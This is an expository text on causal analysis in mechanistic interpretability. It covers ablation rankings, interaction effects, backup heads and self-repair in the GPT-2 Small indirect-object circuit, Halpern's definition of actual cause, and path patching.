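To study interaction effects in a trained model, researchers need a circuit whose parts they already understand. They usually choose the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Zhang and Nanda used the same task to compare noise with swapped names. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the probability of the correct name averaged 49 per cent.

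A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one left. Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the logits and found 26 attention heads that carry out something close to this procedure. They sorted the heads into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the position after its first occurrence |
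| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction | 4 | Send a similar signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
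| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Several checks support these labels. To test whether name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The S-inhibition heads passed on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position had more influence.

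Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model depends on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the story, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent.

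To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar but repeat no name. When they ablated everything outside the circuit this way, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. But when they ablated all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They had expected a much larger drop, which is how they discovered the backup heads.

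### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues returned to this circuit with 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair was a sentence like the one about Mary and John and a version of it with three different names. They measured the noising and denoising effects of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. The table shows one head from each group and a second name mover. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

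| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| L8H10 | S-inhibition | +0.254 | +0.706 | +0.960 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
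| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head but ranks only twelfth by noising. When noising removes its contribution, other heads still supply "Mary", and some of them change their output in response. L9H6 ranks 142nd out of 144 by noising because the model does better without it, even though it is one of the three heads that copy the right answer.

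The induction, duplicate token and previous token heads show the opposite pattern because of the choice of alternative prompt. Denoising runs the model on a sentence about Anna, Tom and Kate, while Y still compares the logits of "Mary" and "John". Restoring L9H9 writes "Mary" directly to the residual stream. Restoring an induction head only gives later heads information about a repeated name, and they cannot copy "Mary" because it is not in the sentence. These heads therefore act like one input of an AND gate whose other input is the presence of the right names.

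The two rankings therefore recover different parts of the circuit. The circuit has 26 heads, so each ranking can be tested by counting how many of them appear in its top 26.

| Group | Heads | In top 26 by noising | In top 26 by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Induction | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Duplicate token | 3 | 3 | 0 |
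| Previous token | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 19 | 14 |

Noising misses half of the backup heads and one name mover. Denoising misses nearly all the heads that detect the repetition. Both rank the negative name movers last because their effects are negative. Ranking by absolute size fixes this, but the other omissions have no equally simple fix. By absolute size, L10H7 has the largest noising effect in the circuit.

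How much the rankings disagree depends on the task and the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared them with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.989 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, it was 0.919 when the alternative prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

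All these figures are averages, and the effects vary widely across prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect.

### Ablating several components together

Researchers usually measure components one at a time and then make claims about a set of them. Interaction makes this step unreliable. For two components A and B,

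joint effect = noising effect of A + noising effect of B + cross-interaction of A and B.

The cross-interaction is the part of the joint effect that the components' separate effects don't account for. A positive value means that each component matters more once the other is removed. In the three small networks, the cross-interaction has the opposite sign to the interaction effect. Noising both parts of the maximum lowers the output by 1, while noising either part alone does nothing, so the cross-interaction is +1. Noising both parts of the product also lowers the output by 1, but so does noising either one alone, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 2 = −1.

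Both positive and negative interactions occur in GPT-2 Small. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition head L8H6 has a noising effect of 1.214 and the induction head L5H5 has one of 1.082. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so noising both has an effect of about 1.79, less than the 2.30 sum of their separate effects. This makes sense if L8H6 relies on L5H5, because ablating L5H5 already removes part of what L8H6 does. The cross-interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head.

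A positive case comes from another task, in which the model continues sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the output measure by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops, so the two MLPs are apparently partly redundant.

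With larger sets of components, the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects can be about as large as that sum. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the separate effects of the three name movers and eight backup heads add up to 0.67, but ablating all eleven together reduces the model's margin by 1.30, about half of its original 2.57. The effects of a random set of eleven heads were approximately additive, so the excess depends on which heads are ablated and not just on how many.

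Single scores cannot predict such results because they come from runs in which everything else is intact. The joint effect depends on runs in which other components are also missing, and those runs contain separate information. Measuring all pairs doesn't solve the problem either. In a network with Y = max(A, B, C), where all three parts change from 1 to 0, noising any one part has no effect, and neither does noising any two. Only noising all three changes the output. For a set of any size, the exact formula is

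joint effect = sum of the single noising effects + sum of the cross-interactions of every subset with two or more members.

For 26 heads, there are 67,108,837 such subsets.

### Interaction as a warning sign

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against looking for a measurement free of interaction, because the denoising ranking, which leaves the interaction out, misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. They recommend reporting the interaction effect as a separate finding, as epidemiologists do. For example, one study of *H. pylori* infection linked alcohol to a higher risk in younger people and a lower risk in older people. Averaging over both groups would have hidden this difference.

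Following the advice takes little compute for single components, because the interaction effect needs no runs beyond those for the noising and denoising effects. For the heads of GPT-2 Small, those effects take 290 runs per pair of prompts. A large interaction is a clear sign that the component's score would change in another context. The values also fit the groups in the indirect-object circuit fairly well, since all three name movers have negative interactions, and all the S-inhibition, duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have positive ones.

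A small interaction effect doesn't show that a component's score is reliable. L11H2, one of the backup heads, has a noising effect of −0.359 and an interaction effect of only +0.002, so it seems to harm the task slightly in any context. But its cross-interaction with the three name movers is +0.596. When those heads are removed, its effect becomes −0.359 + 0.596 = +0.237, and it helps. L10H10 shows the reverse pattern, with an interaction effect of −0.368, like that of a typical backup, but a cross-interaction with the name movers of −0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. The interaction effect compares only two states of the rest of the network, all original and all alternative, but a backup head matters in a third state, where a few specific heads are missing.

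The signs of the interaction effects are also hard to interpret without knowing what the heads do. The negative name movers have positive interactions, just like the S-inhibition heads, although the two groups have different functions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could match the numbers to functions because Wang and colleagues had already labelled the heads, partly by ablating whole groups. GPT-2 Small also divides this task among fairly distinct groups of heads. In a model where each head performed a little of every function, each interaction effect would mix several relationships, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues acknowledge would make it difficult to interpret. The effects also depend on the chosen prompts, and in this task they largely disappear when the alternative prompt only swaps the two names.

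Interaction effects can suggest which combinations to test, but the combinations still have to be tested, and even good labels are an imperfect guide. Wang and colleagues checked whether their circuit was complete by ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and comparing the logit differences. A complete circuit should respond as the full model does, whichever heads are ablated. The logit differences stayed close when they ablated random sets of heads or whole functional groups. They then built up sets one head at a time, always adding the head that most increased the gap between the circuit and the full model. The gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, and most of the sets that produced large gaps mixed heads from several groups in ways that Wang and colleagues could not explain.

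## Redundant and backup components

When two components can each produce a behaviour alone, ablating either one may change nothing, because the other still produces it. Philosophers have long illustrated this problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a glass bottle.

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In one version, both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment and shatter it. This is overdetermination, where several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone. In the other version, Billy's aim is just as good, but Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before his arrives. This is preemption, where one cause acts and a backup would have acted in its place.

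Neither throw passes the "but for" test in either version, because the other rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. When the throws are simultaneous, the test implies that neither was a cause, although the bottle would have stayed intact if nobody had thrown. When Suzy's rock arrives first, the test correctly rules out Billy's throw, but it also rules out the throw by Suzy, whose rock did shatter the bottle.

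### Why single ablations miss components

Ablating one component at a time is a "but for" test, so, as Mueller argued in 2024, it systematically misses components whose effects are duplicated by others. Simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life, but a network layer has thousands of neurons producing output at once, and some of them have similar effects. Engineers can prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance, which suggests that much of the original was redundant.

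One neuron might detect geographical terms and another political terms, with both pushing a later unit towards predicting country names. On a narrow set of prompts, the two neurons may have almost the same effect, and ablating either one alone will do little. More varied prompts would help to distinguish their effects.

Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, single ablations would consistently overlook those kinds, and the resulting picture of the network would be biased as well as incomplete. This bias would be a problem even for someone willing to miss a few components because there are so many to search.

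Another objection is that the bottle either breaks or doesn't, while effects in a network come in degrees. Mueller accepts that this makes partial causes easier to handle, but ablating redundant components one at a time can still understate their effects. Suppose two neurons feed a unit whose output levels off at 1, and the output is 0.998 when both are active, 0.881 when one is and 0.119 when neither is. Ablating either neuron lowers the output by 0.117, and ablating both lowers it by 0.879. The two individual effects add up to only about a quarter of the joint effect. Researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and a threshold of 0.2 would exclude both neurons.

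Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The documented cases, such as the backup heads of the indirect-object circuit, were preemption. He also notes that when several components push towards the same output, their contributions usually add up, so each is detectable. He explains what single ablations could miss without establishing how much they miss in practice.

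He also writes that in a case of preemption, ablation would find the first cause and miss only the backup. That is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. If the backup can fully replace the first cause, as Billy's throw can, ablating either one alone changes nothing, and the search misses both.

### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that handles the bottle correctly, and Halpern later modified it. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, give the modified version. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

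1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they are held at the values they actually had and X is changed, the outcome no longer occurs.
3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets condition 2.

The second condition is the "but for" test with some variables held fixed. For the version in which Suzy's rock arrives first, the model needs a variable for each throw and one for each hit:

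Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle, so we may hold "Billy hits" at "no". If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same argument fails for Billy, because his throw would matter only if we held "Suzy hits" at "no", and it was actually "yes".

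When both rocks hit at once, the bottle shatters even if the other throw is removed, because Billy's hit is held at its actual value. Neither throw meets condition 2 alone, so neither is a cause by itself. The two throws together are a cause, since the bottle survives if both are removed, and each throw is therefore part of a cause.

The definition carries over directly to a network with two heads. Let x be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative, and let

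P = x

Q = max(0, x − P)

Y = P + Q

On the original prompt, the primary component P is 1, its backup Q is 0 and the output Y is 1. If we ablate P by setting it to 0, Q rises to 1 and Y doesn't change. If we set P to 0 and also hold Q at its original value of 0, Y falls to 0. P is therefore an actual cause of the output, and Q is not.

Interpretability researchers call this freezing. They ablate a component and keep some or all of the later ones at their values from the normal run. Freezing everything else gives the component's direct effect on the output, which is Halpern's test with as many variables held fixed as possible. But a head that only passes information to later heads has no direct effect, so freezing all the later heads makes it look irrelevant. Freezing only the backup avoids this, but the researcher has to know which component is the backup.

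Freezing also describes a run that would never happen by itself, and Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, asks why anyone should care what would happen if a backup were ignored. He complains that philosophers have argued almost entirely about how to ignore it. His own answer is that people are often unsure of their causal model and should also consider simpler models that fit what they have observed. One such model has no link from Billy's hit to the bottle, so whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy's throw, and he therefore counts her throw as a cause. This reason is weaker for a neural network, whose equations are all known. Researchers have a more practical reason for freezing. In the normal run P produces the output and Q is inactive, and only the frozen run shows how much P contributes.

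### Evidence that networks compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared frozen and ordinary ablations in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured how each layer affected the logit of the model's top answer. A layer's direct effect was what its own output added to that logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect was the change in the logit when they swapped in the layer's output from other prompts and let the later layers recompute.

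"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that in most layers and on most prompts, ablating a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect. McGrath et al. had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers after it. When they ablated the attention part of layer 18 on one prompt, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

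In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies self-repair beyond factual prompts, ablating single heads instead of whole layers. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

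Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on up to a million tokens of ordinary training text, in several families of models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda think that this incompleteness limits how much self-repair harms circuit research. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even when ablation understates their effects. Components near the threshold for inclusion in a circuit are more likely to be misclassified.

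One explanation involves no other component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the divisor falls to a smaller number S' and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect.

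Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S' is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, so a 2 per cent change in scale produces 0.19 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda confirmed the effect with heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation follows the heads. They estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but regard this figure as a rough guide.

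Another proposed explanation for self-repair is that some later neurons stop erasing an attention head's output when that head is ablated. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes what the neuron was responding to, so the neuron stops subtracting and the logit falls by only 0.3x. The head's direct effect was x, so the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, a single neuron restored at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

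Freezing does not distinguish an eraser from a backup, because the direct effect is larger than the total effect in both cases. They differ in the normal run, where an eraser makes the answer less likely and a pure backup has no effect.

Rushing and Nanda also tentatively suggest that networks have backups because each layer may correct errors that remain in the answer held in the residual stream. A later head would then supply the name only if an earlier head hadn't. In support of this, backup name movers start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired, so this explanation can't cover every head.

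### Ablations as doses

An ablation compares a network only with and without a component, so it can't show whether a backup switches on after damage or always responds in proportion to the shortfall. In the two-head network, Q responds proportionally, with Q = x − P whenever P is between 0 and 1. Suppose Q were instead a switch that outputs 1 if P falls below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Both versions give Q = 0 in the normal run and Q = 1 when P is removed. Setting P to 0.75 distinguishes them, because the proportional head then outputs 0.25 and the switch still outputs 0.

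Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran tests of this kind and concluded that the apparent repair was mostly proportional. They put every replacement value on one scale. Let a(x) be the component's activation on the original prompt, a(x') its activation on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

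λ = 2(m − v) / (a(x') − a(x)).

The dose is +1 when the component keeps its normal value, −1 when it takes its value from the matched prompt, and 0 at the midpoint between the two. An example is the one-component network used earlier to compare replacements, where M = 5 + S and Y = 3M − 15.

| Replacement on "The manager" | Value of M | Dose | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 | 0 |
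| Mean | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Matched prompt | 4 | −1 | −6 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | −18 |

Y changes by 3 for each unit of dose. The three ablations are the same intervention at different strengths, and zero ablation is by far the strongest because M is never close to zero.

The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The output measure was the average logit of the right verdict words minus that of the wrong ones. One neuron in Llama, and two in each of the other models, accounted for more than half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a series of doses. To measure a later unit's contribution at each dose, they replaced its value with the one it had on the partner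 statement and recorded how far the output fell. In the partner run, they set the core neurons to the mirror-image dose.

They propose that a unit's contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ.

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the coupling. As the core's signal weakens, a unit with a negative γ, called a counterweight, contributes more, while a unit with a positive γ, called a relay, contributes less.

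Suppose a counterweight contributes 0.2 on its own and has a coupling of γ = −0.5. It contributes −0.3 in the normal run (dose 1), +0.2 when the intervention uses the midpoint (dose 0) and +0.7 when it uses the matched prompt (dose −1). Measured as the change from the normal run, self-repair is 0.5 with the midpoint and 1.0 with the matched prompt. The coupling is the same in both experiments, so the results differ only because the interventions differ in size.

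The dose also matters when replacements are random. If they come from a pool with equal numbers of true and false statements, the dose is close to +1 about half the time and close to −1 the rest of the time. Some draws change almost nothing and others reverse the signal, which looks like noisy self-repair. Means are neutral on average, but when a component has nearly the same value on both statements of a pair, even a mean can produce a large dose, with a magnitude of up to 5.1 in these experiments. Rushing and Nanda drew their replacements from general text, and nobody has measured how much of the noise they found comes from varying doses.

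The core neurons could affect 81 of the later units under study. Of these, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for networks in general, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected units whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true" and "lie". They describe all 68 as following the law, but a nonzero slope doesn't show that the relationship is linear. Better evidence for linearity comes from lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, which predicted the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5 with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well, and that the response levels off beyond −1. The example with zero ablation at −5 would therefore lie outside the range where the evidence supports the law.

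A counterweight can still favor the right answer. With own = 0.8 instead of 0.2, the unit in the example would contribute +0.3 normally and +1.3 at dose −1, so it would look like a backup. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This supports the idea that at least some known backups are proportional.

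Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests. The two figures needn't conflict, because swapping in a value from a matched prompt may not reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas removing a head's contribution usually does.

This account makes self-repair less mysterious because the network doesn't have to detect any damage. Ablating a single component still understates its contribution, whether the compensation is proportional or switches on only after the ablation. The evidence for the account also comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues say they can't rule out components that are truly inactive until something else fails.

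### Finding the components that single ablations miss

Mueller recommends injecting activity as well as removing it. A researcher gives a component its active value in a run where it would normally be inactive and checks whether the behaviour appears. This is called denoising when the prompts are matched, but it also works without matched prompts. The table shows the size of the change in Y under each possible test, for the backup network and for a network with simultaneous causes, where P = x, Q = x and Y = max(P, Q).

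| Test | Simultaneous: P | Simultaneous: Q | Backup: P | Backup: Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one head, freeze the other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inject one head on the alternative prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Injection finds every head that single removal misses. It shows that a head can produce the output, but not that it did so in the normal run. Freezing is the only test here that distinguishes P from its backup, so the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found by comparing noising with denoising could be either kind of redundancy. Like denoising, injection misses the parts of an AND gate, so it can't replace removal.

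Removing sets of components works in both networks, but the number of possible sets grows quickly with the size of the set and the number of components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing every triple on 1,000 prompts would take about 487 million runs. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, which form 719,400 pairs and about 287 million triples.

Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, building up the set one head at a time as Vig and colleagues did. Choosing ten of 144 heads this way takes 1,395 runs per prompt. But if two heads are perfect substitutes, neither has any effect alone, so nothing leads the search to pick the first one. If it happens to include one, the next step finds the other. With three perfect substitutes, the search has to include two by chance before it can find the third.

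The task is easier when a researcher already knows part of the circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the known heads and ranks every other head by how much its ablation effect grows as a result:

score = size of the effect with the known heads removed − size of the effect with them intact.

In the two-head network, Q scores 1 because ablating it does nothing while P is present but lowers Y by 1 once P is removed. A head that never matters scores 0, as does one that contributes equally with or without P. The paper also proves that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because the results can be exactly the same for both.

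The paper tests the method on the indirect-object circuit, using the three name movers as the known heads. Scoring the remaining 141 heads takes 284 runs per prompt. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best score from the intact model. The method's figure fell to about 40 per cent when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the method isn't just picking out heads that respond to any disturbance.

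Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirmed that the backups do the repairing. The backups also contributed more with each name mover removed. This is consistent with a proportional response, but tests it less directly than making graded changes to a single head's output.

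Another 2026 approach, by Xu, looks for heads that are active on the same inputs. In the paper's comparison, a score of this kind ranked the backups almost as well, at 93 per cent. But removing its top eight heads along with the name movers gave a logit difference that was 1.79 away from the one produced by removing the documented backups. The distance was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for eight random heads, so on this measure the score did worse than chance and conditional co-ablation did only modestly better.

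Other circuits are a harder test because nobody has labelled their backups. In these circuits, the researchers compared each head's score with the extra loss from freezing that head after removing the known heads. The two measures agreed in direction in 11 of 12 cases, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12.

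## Chains of dependence and paths through the network

A network's output can depend on component B, and B on component A, without the output depending on A. Researchers often assume otherwise when they join components into a circuit. Mueller applies to neural networks an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Without the boulder the hiker would not have ducked, and without ducking the hiker would have died. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never rolled, so the hiker's survival does not depend on the boulder.

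Counterfactual dependence is not transitive. If C depends on B and B depends on A, C may still not depend on A. Lewis nevertheless counted any chain of dependences as causation, partly to deal with preemption. His account therefore implies that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

The same thing happens in a network with two equations:

B = A

Y = 1 − A + B

Let A be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative.

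| Run | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternative prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original prompt, B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative prompt, B set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

B depends on A, and Y depends on B for the original prompt, but changing A leaves Y at 1. Raising A from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of −1 on Y and an indirect effect of +1 through B, which cancel. The first three rows match Hall's story if A is the boulder, B is ducking and Y = 1 means survival.

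Dependence can also fail to carry through a chain when there is only one path, with no second path to cancel the effect. In an example by McDermott, a dog bites Jim's right hand, so he presses a detonator with his left hand, and the bomb goes off. The bite determines which hand he uses, and the explosion depends on his pressing the detonator, but the explosion does not depend on the bite. For a network version, let A be +1 or −1, with B = A and Y = B². Setting B to zero lowers Y from 1 to 0. Switching A from +1 to −1 changes B but leaves Y at 1, because A can never make B zero.

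### Halpern's conditions

Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives two sets of conditions under which C depends on A when B depends on A and C depends on B.

The first set requires that changing A to some alternative value gives B a value b, and that C differs from its original value when A has that same alternative value and B equals b. A billiards shot meets these conditions. If the player doesn't shoot, the first ball stays still, and if the player doesn't shoot and the first ball stays still, the second ball stays still too.

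The second set has two requirements:

1. B lies on every path from A to C.
2. For every value that B can take, some value of A produces it.

The hiker example fails the first requirement because the boulder can also kill the hiker directly. Jim's case fails the second because he presses the button whatever the dog does.

Mueller thinks that neither set of conditions will often hold in a neural network. He doubts the first because so many neurons influence B that A alone is unlikely to determine its value. But Halpern evaluates the conditions in one fixed context, which for a network means one prompt. A therefore has to determine B's value only on that prompt, with everything else unchanged, and it always does. Halpern also proves that the first set is necessary as well as sufficient. In a network, the first set holds exactly when changing A changes C, which a researcher can test directly.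 A's effects on C probably rarely cancel exactly when activations vary continuously, so the first set may hold quite often, though the effect of A on C may be tiny.

Mueller's case against the second set is stronger. A neuron can usually affect a later neuron through any of the neurons in between, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. He expects B to lie on every path only if B is a bottleneck, such as the whole residual stream after a layer, and concludes that chains through a bottleneck would be transitive. The residual stream is a bottleneck only if it includes every position in the text, since attention can carry information around any single position.

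Even then, the second requirement fails, because a single neuron can move the residual stream in only one direction and so can't produce every value the stream can take. Suppose the stream has two entries, a neuron writes only to the first, and later layers read only the second. The stream depends on the neuron and the output depends on the stream, but the neuron has no effect on the output. So a chain through a bottleneck can fail even though no route around the bottleneck can cancel the effect.

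Given how researchers build circuits, thresholds probably break more chains of dependence than exact cancellation does. Suppose removing A lowers B by 30 per cent, removing B lowers the output by 30 per cent, and the effects are proportional. Removing A then lowers the output by 9 per cent. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, both links count as important but A's effect on the output does not.

### The succession feature in Pythia 70M

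Mueller found a case of this kind in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had extracted a circuit of sparse autoencoder features for continuing numbered lists, such as predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit combined a mechanism that copied earlier elements of the list with one that promoted the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism relied on a succession feature in the attention output of layer 3. This feature had no incoming connections in the circuit, so the circuit did not explain how the model recognised a sequence.

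Mueller ran the same search again but replaced the output measure with the activation of the succession feature. He estimated the effects of the nearly 600,000 features from gradients instead of zeroing each one. The new circuit contained features that the old one had missed, including two chains:

| Layer | Numbers | Commas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Specific numbers | All commas |
| 1 | Sequences of numbers in any order | Commas within lists of numbers |
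| 2 | Increasing sequences | Commas and items in comma-separated number lists |

These results support the label "succession" but narrow it, because the feature responds mainly to numbers rather than to ordered lists in general. Mueller labelled the features by hand and calls the case an anecdote, so this example does not show how often circuits have such gaps.

The search also found features that respond inside citations containing a number. These may reflect the many citations in this dataset more than the way the model continues lists, which is the difficulty with searching for everything that affects an intermediate feature. A graph that includes every local dependence is more complete but soon becomes too large to understand. Requiring every component to have a clear effect on the output keeps the graph short, but can omit the steps that build an important feature.

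Mueller recommends choosing components according to the purpose. Components that affect the output may be enough for editing or pruning a model, but predicting its behavior on new inputs requires at least some of the intermediate steps. He also suggests searching with more varied data and testing on separate data, which should remove features that matter only for one kind of text.

### Effects along a path

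Cancellation hides an effect only when researchers add up all the paths, so another approach is to measure each path separately. Halpern and Pass give an example in which gender affects a loan applicant's salary and perceived reliability, which both affect the loan decision. Someone who considers salary a legitimate reason for the decision, but not perceived reliability, will want to know the effect of gender through salary alone. They can measure it by changing gender while holding perceived reliability at its actual value.

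This is a path-specific effect, the change in the outcome when a change in the input travels only along chosen paths and all other paths carry the original input. In the loan example, perceived reliability can be held fixed because it lies only on the unwanted path. A residual stream often offers nothing of the kind to hold fixed. Take a network with four nodes, an input x, two layers A and B, and an output Y:

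A = 2x

B = max(0, x + A − 1)

Y = x + A + B

As in a transformer, B reads the sum of everything before it. Let x be 1 on the original prompt, which makes Y 5, and 0 on the alternative, which makes Y 0. To measure the path x → A → B → Y, we have to let a change in A reach B without reaching Y directly. But A's direct route to Y contains no component we could hold fixed.

Path patching solves this. Wang and colleagues introduced it for connections between attention heads, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. In this example it works as follows:

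1. Run the network on the alternative prompt and save A = 0.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save x = 1, A = 2 and Y = 5.
3. Recompute B with the original x but the alternative A. This gives B = max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0.
4. Recompute Y with this new B and the original x and A. This gives Y = 1 + 2 + 0 = 3.

The effect of the path is 3 − 5 = −2. To treat all the paths in the same way, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the network with a separate copy of the input for each path:

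Y = x₁ + 2x₂ + max(0, x₃ + 2x₄ − 1).

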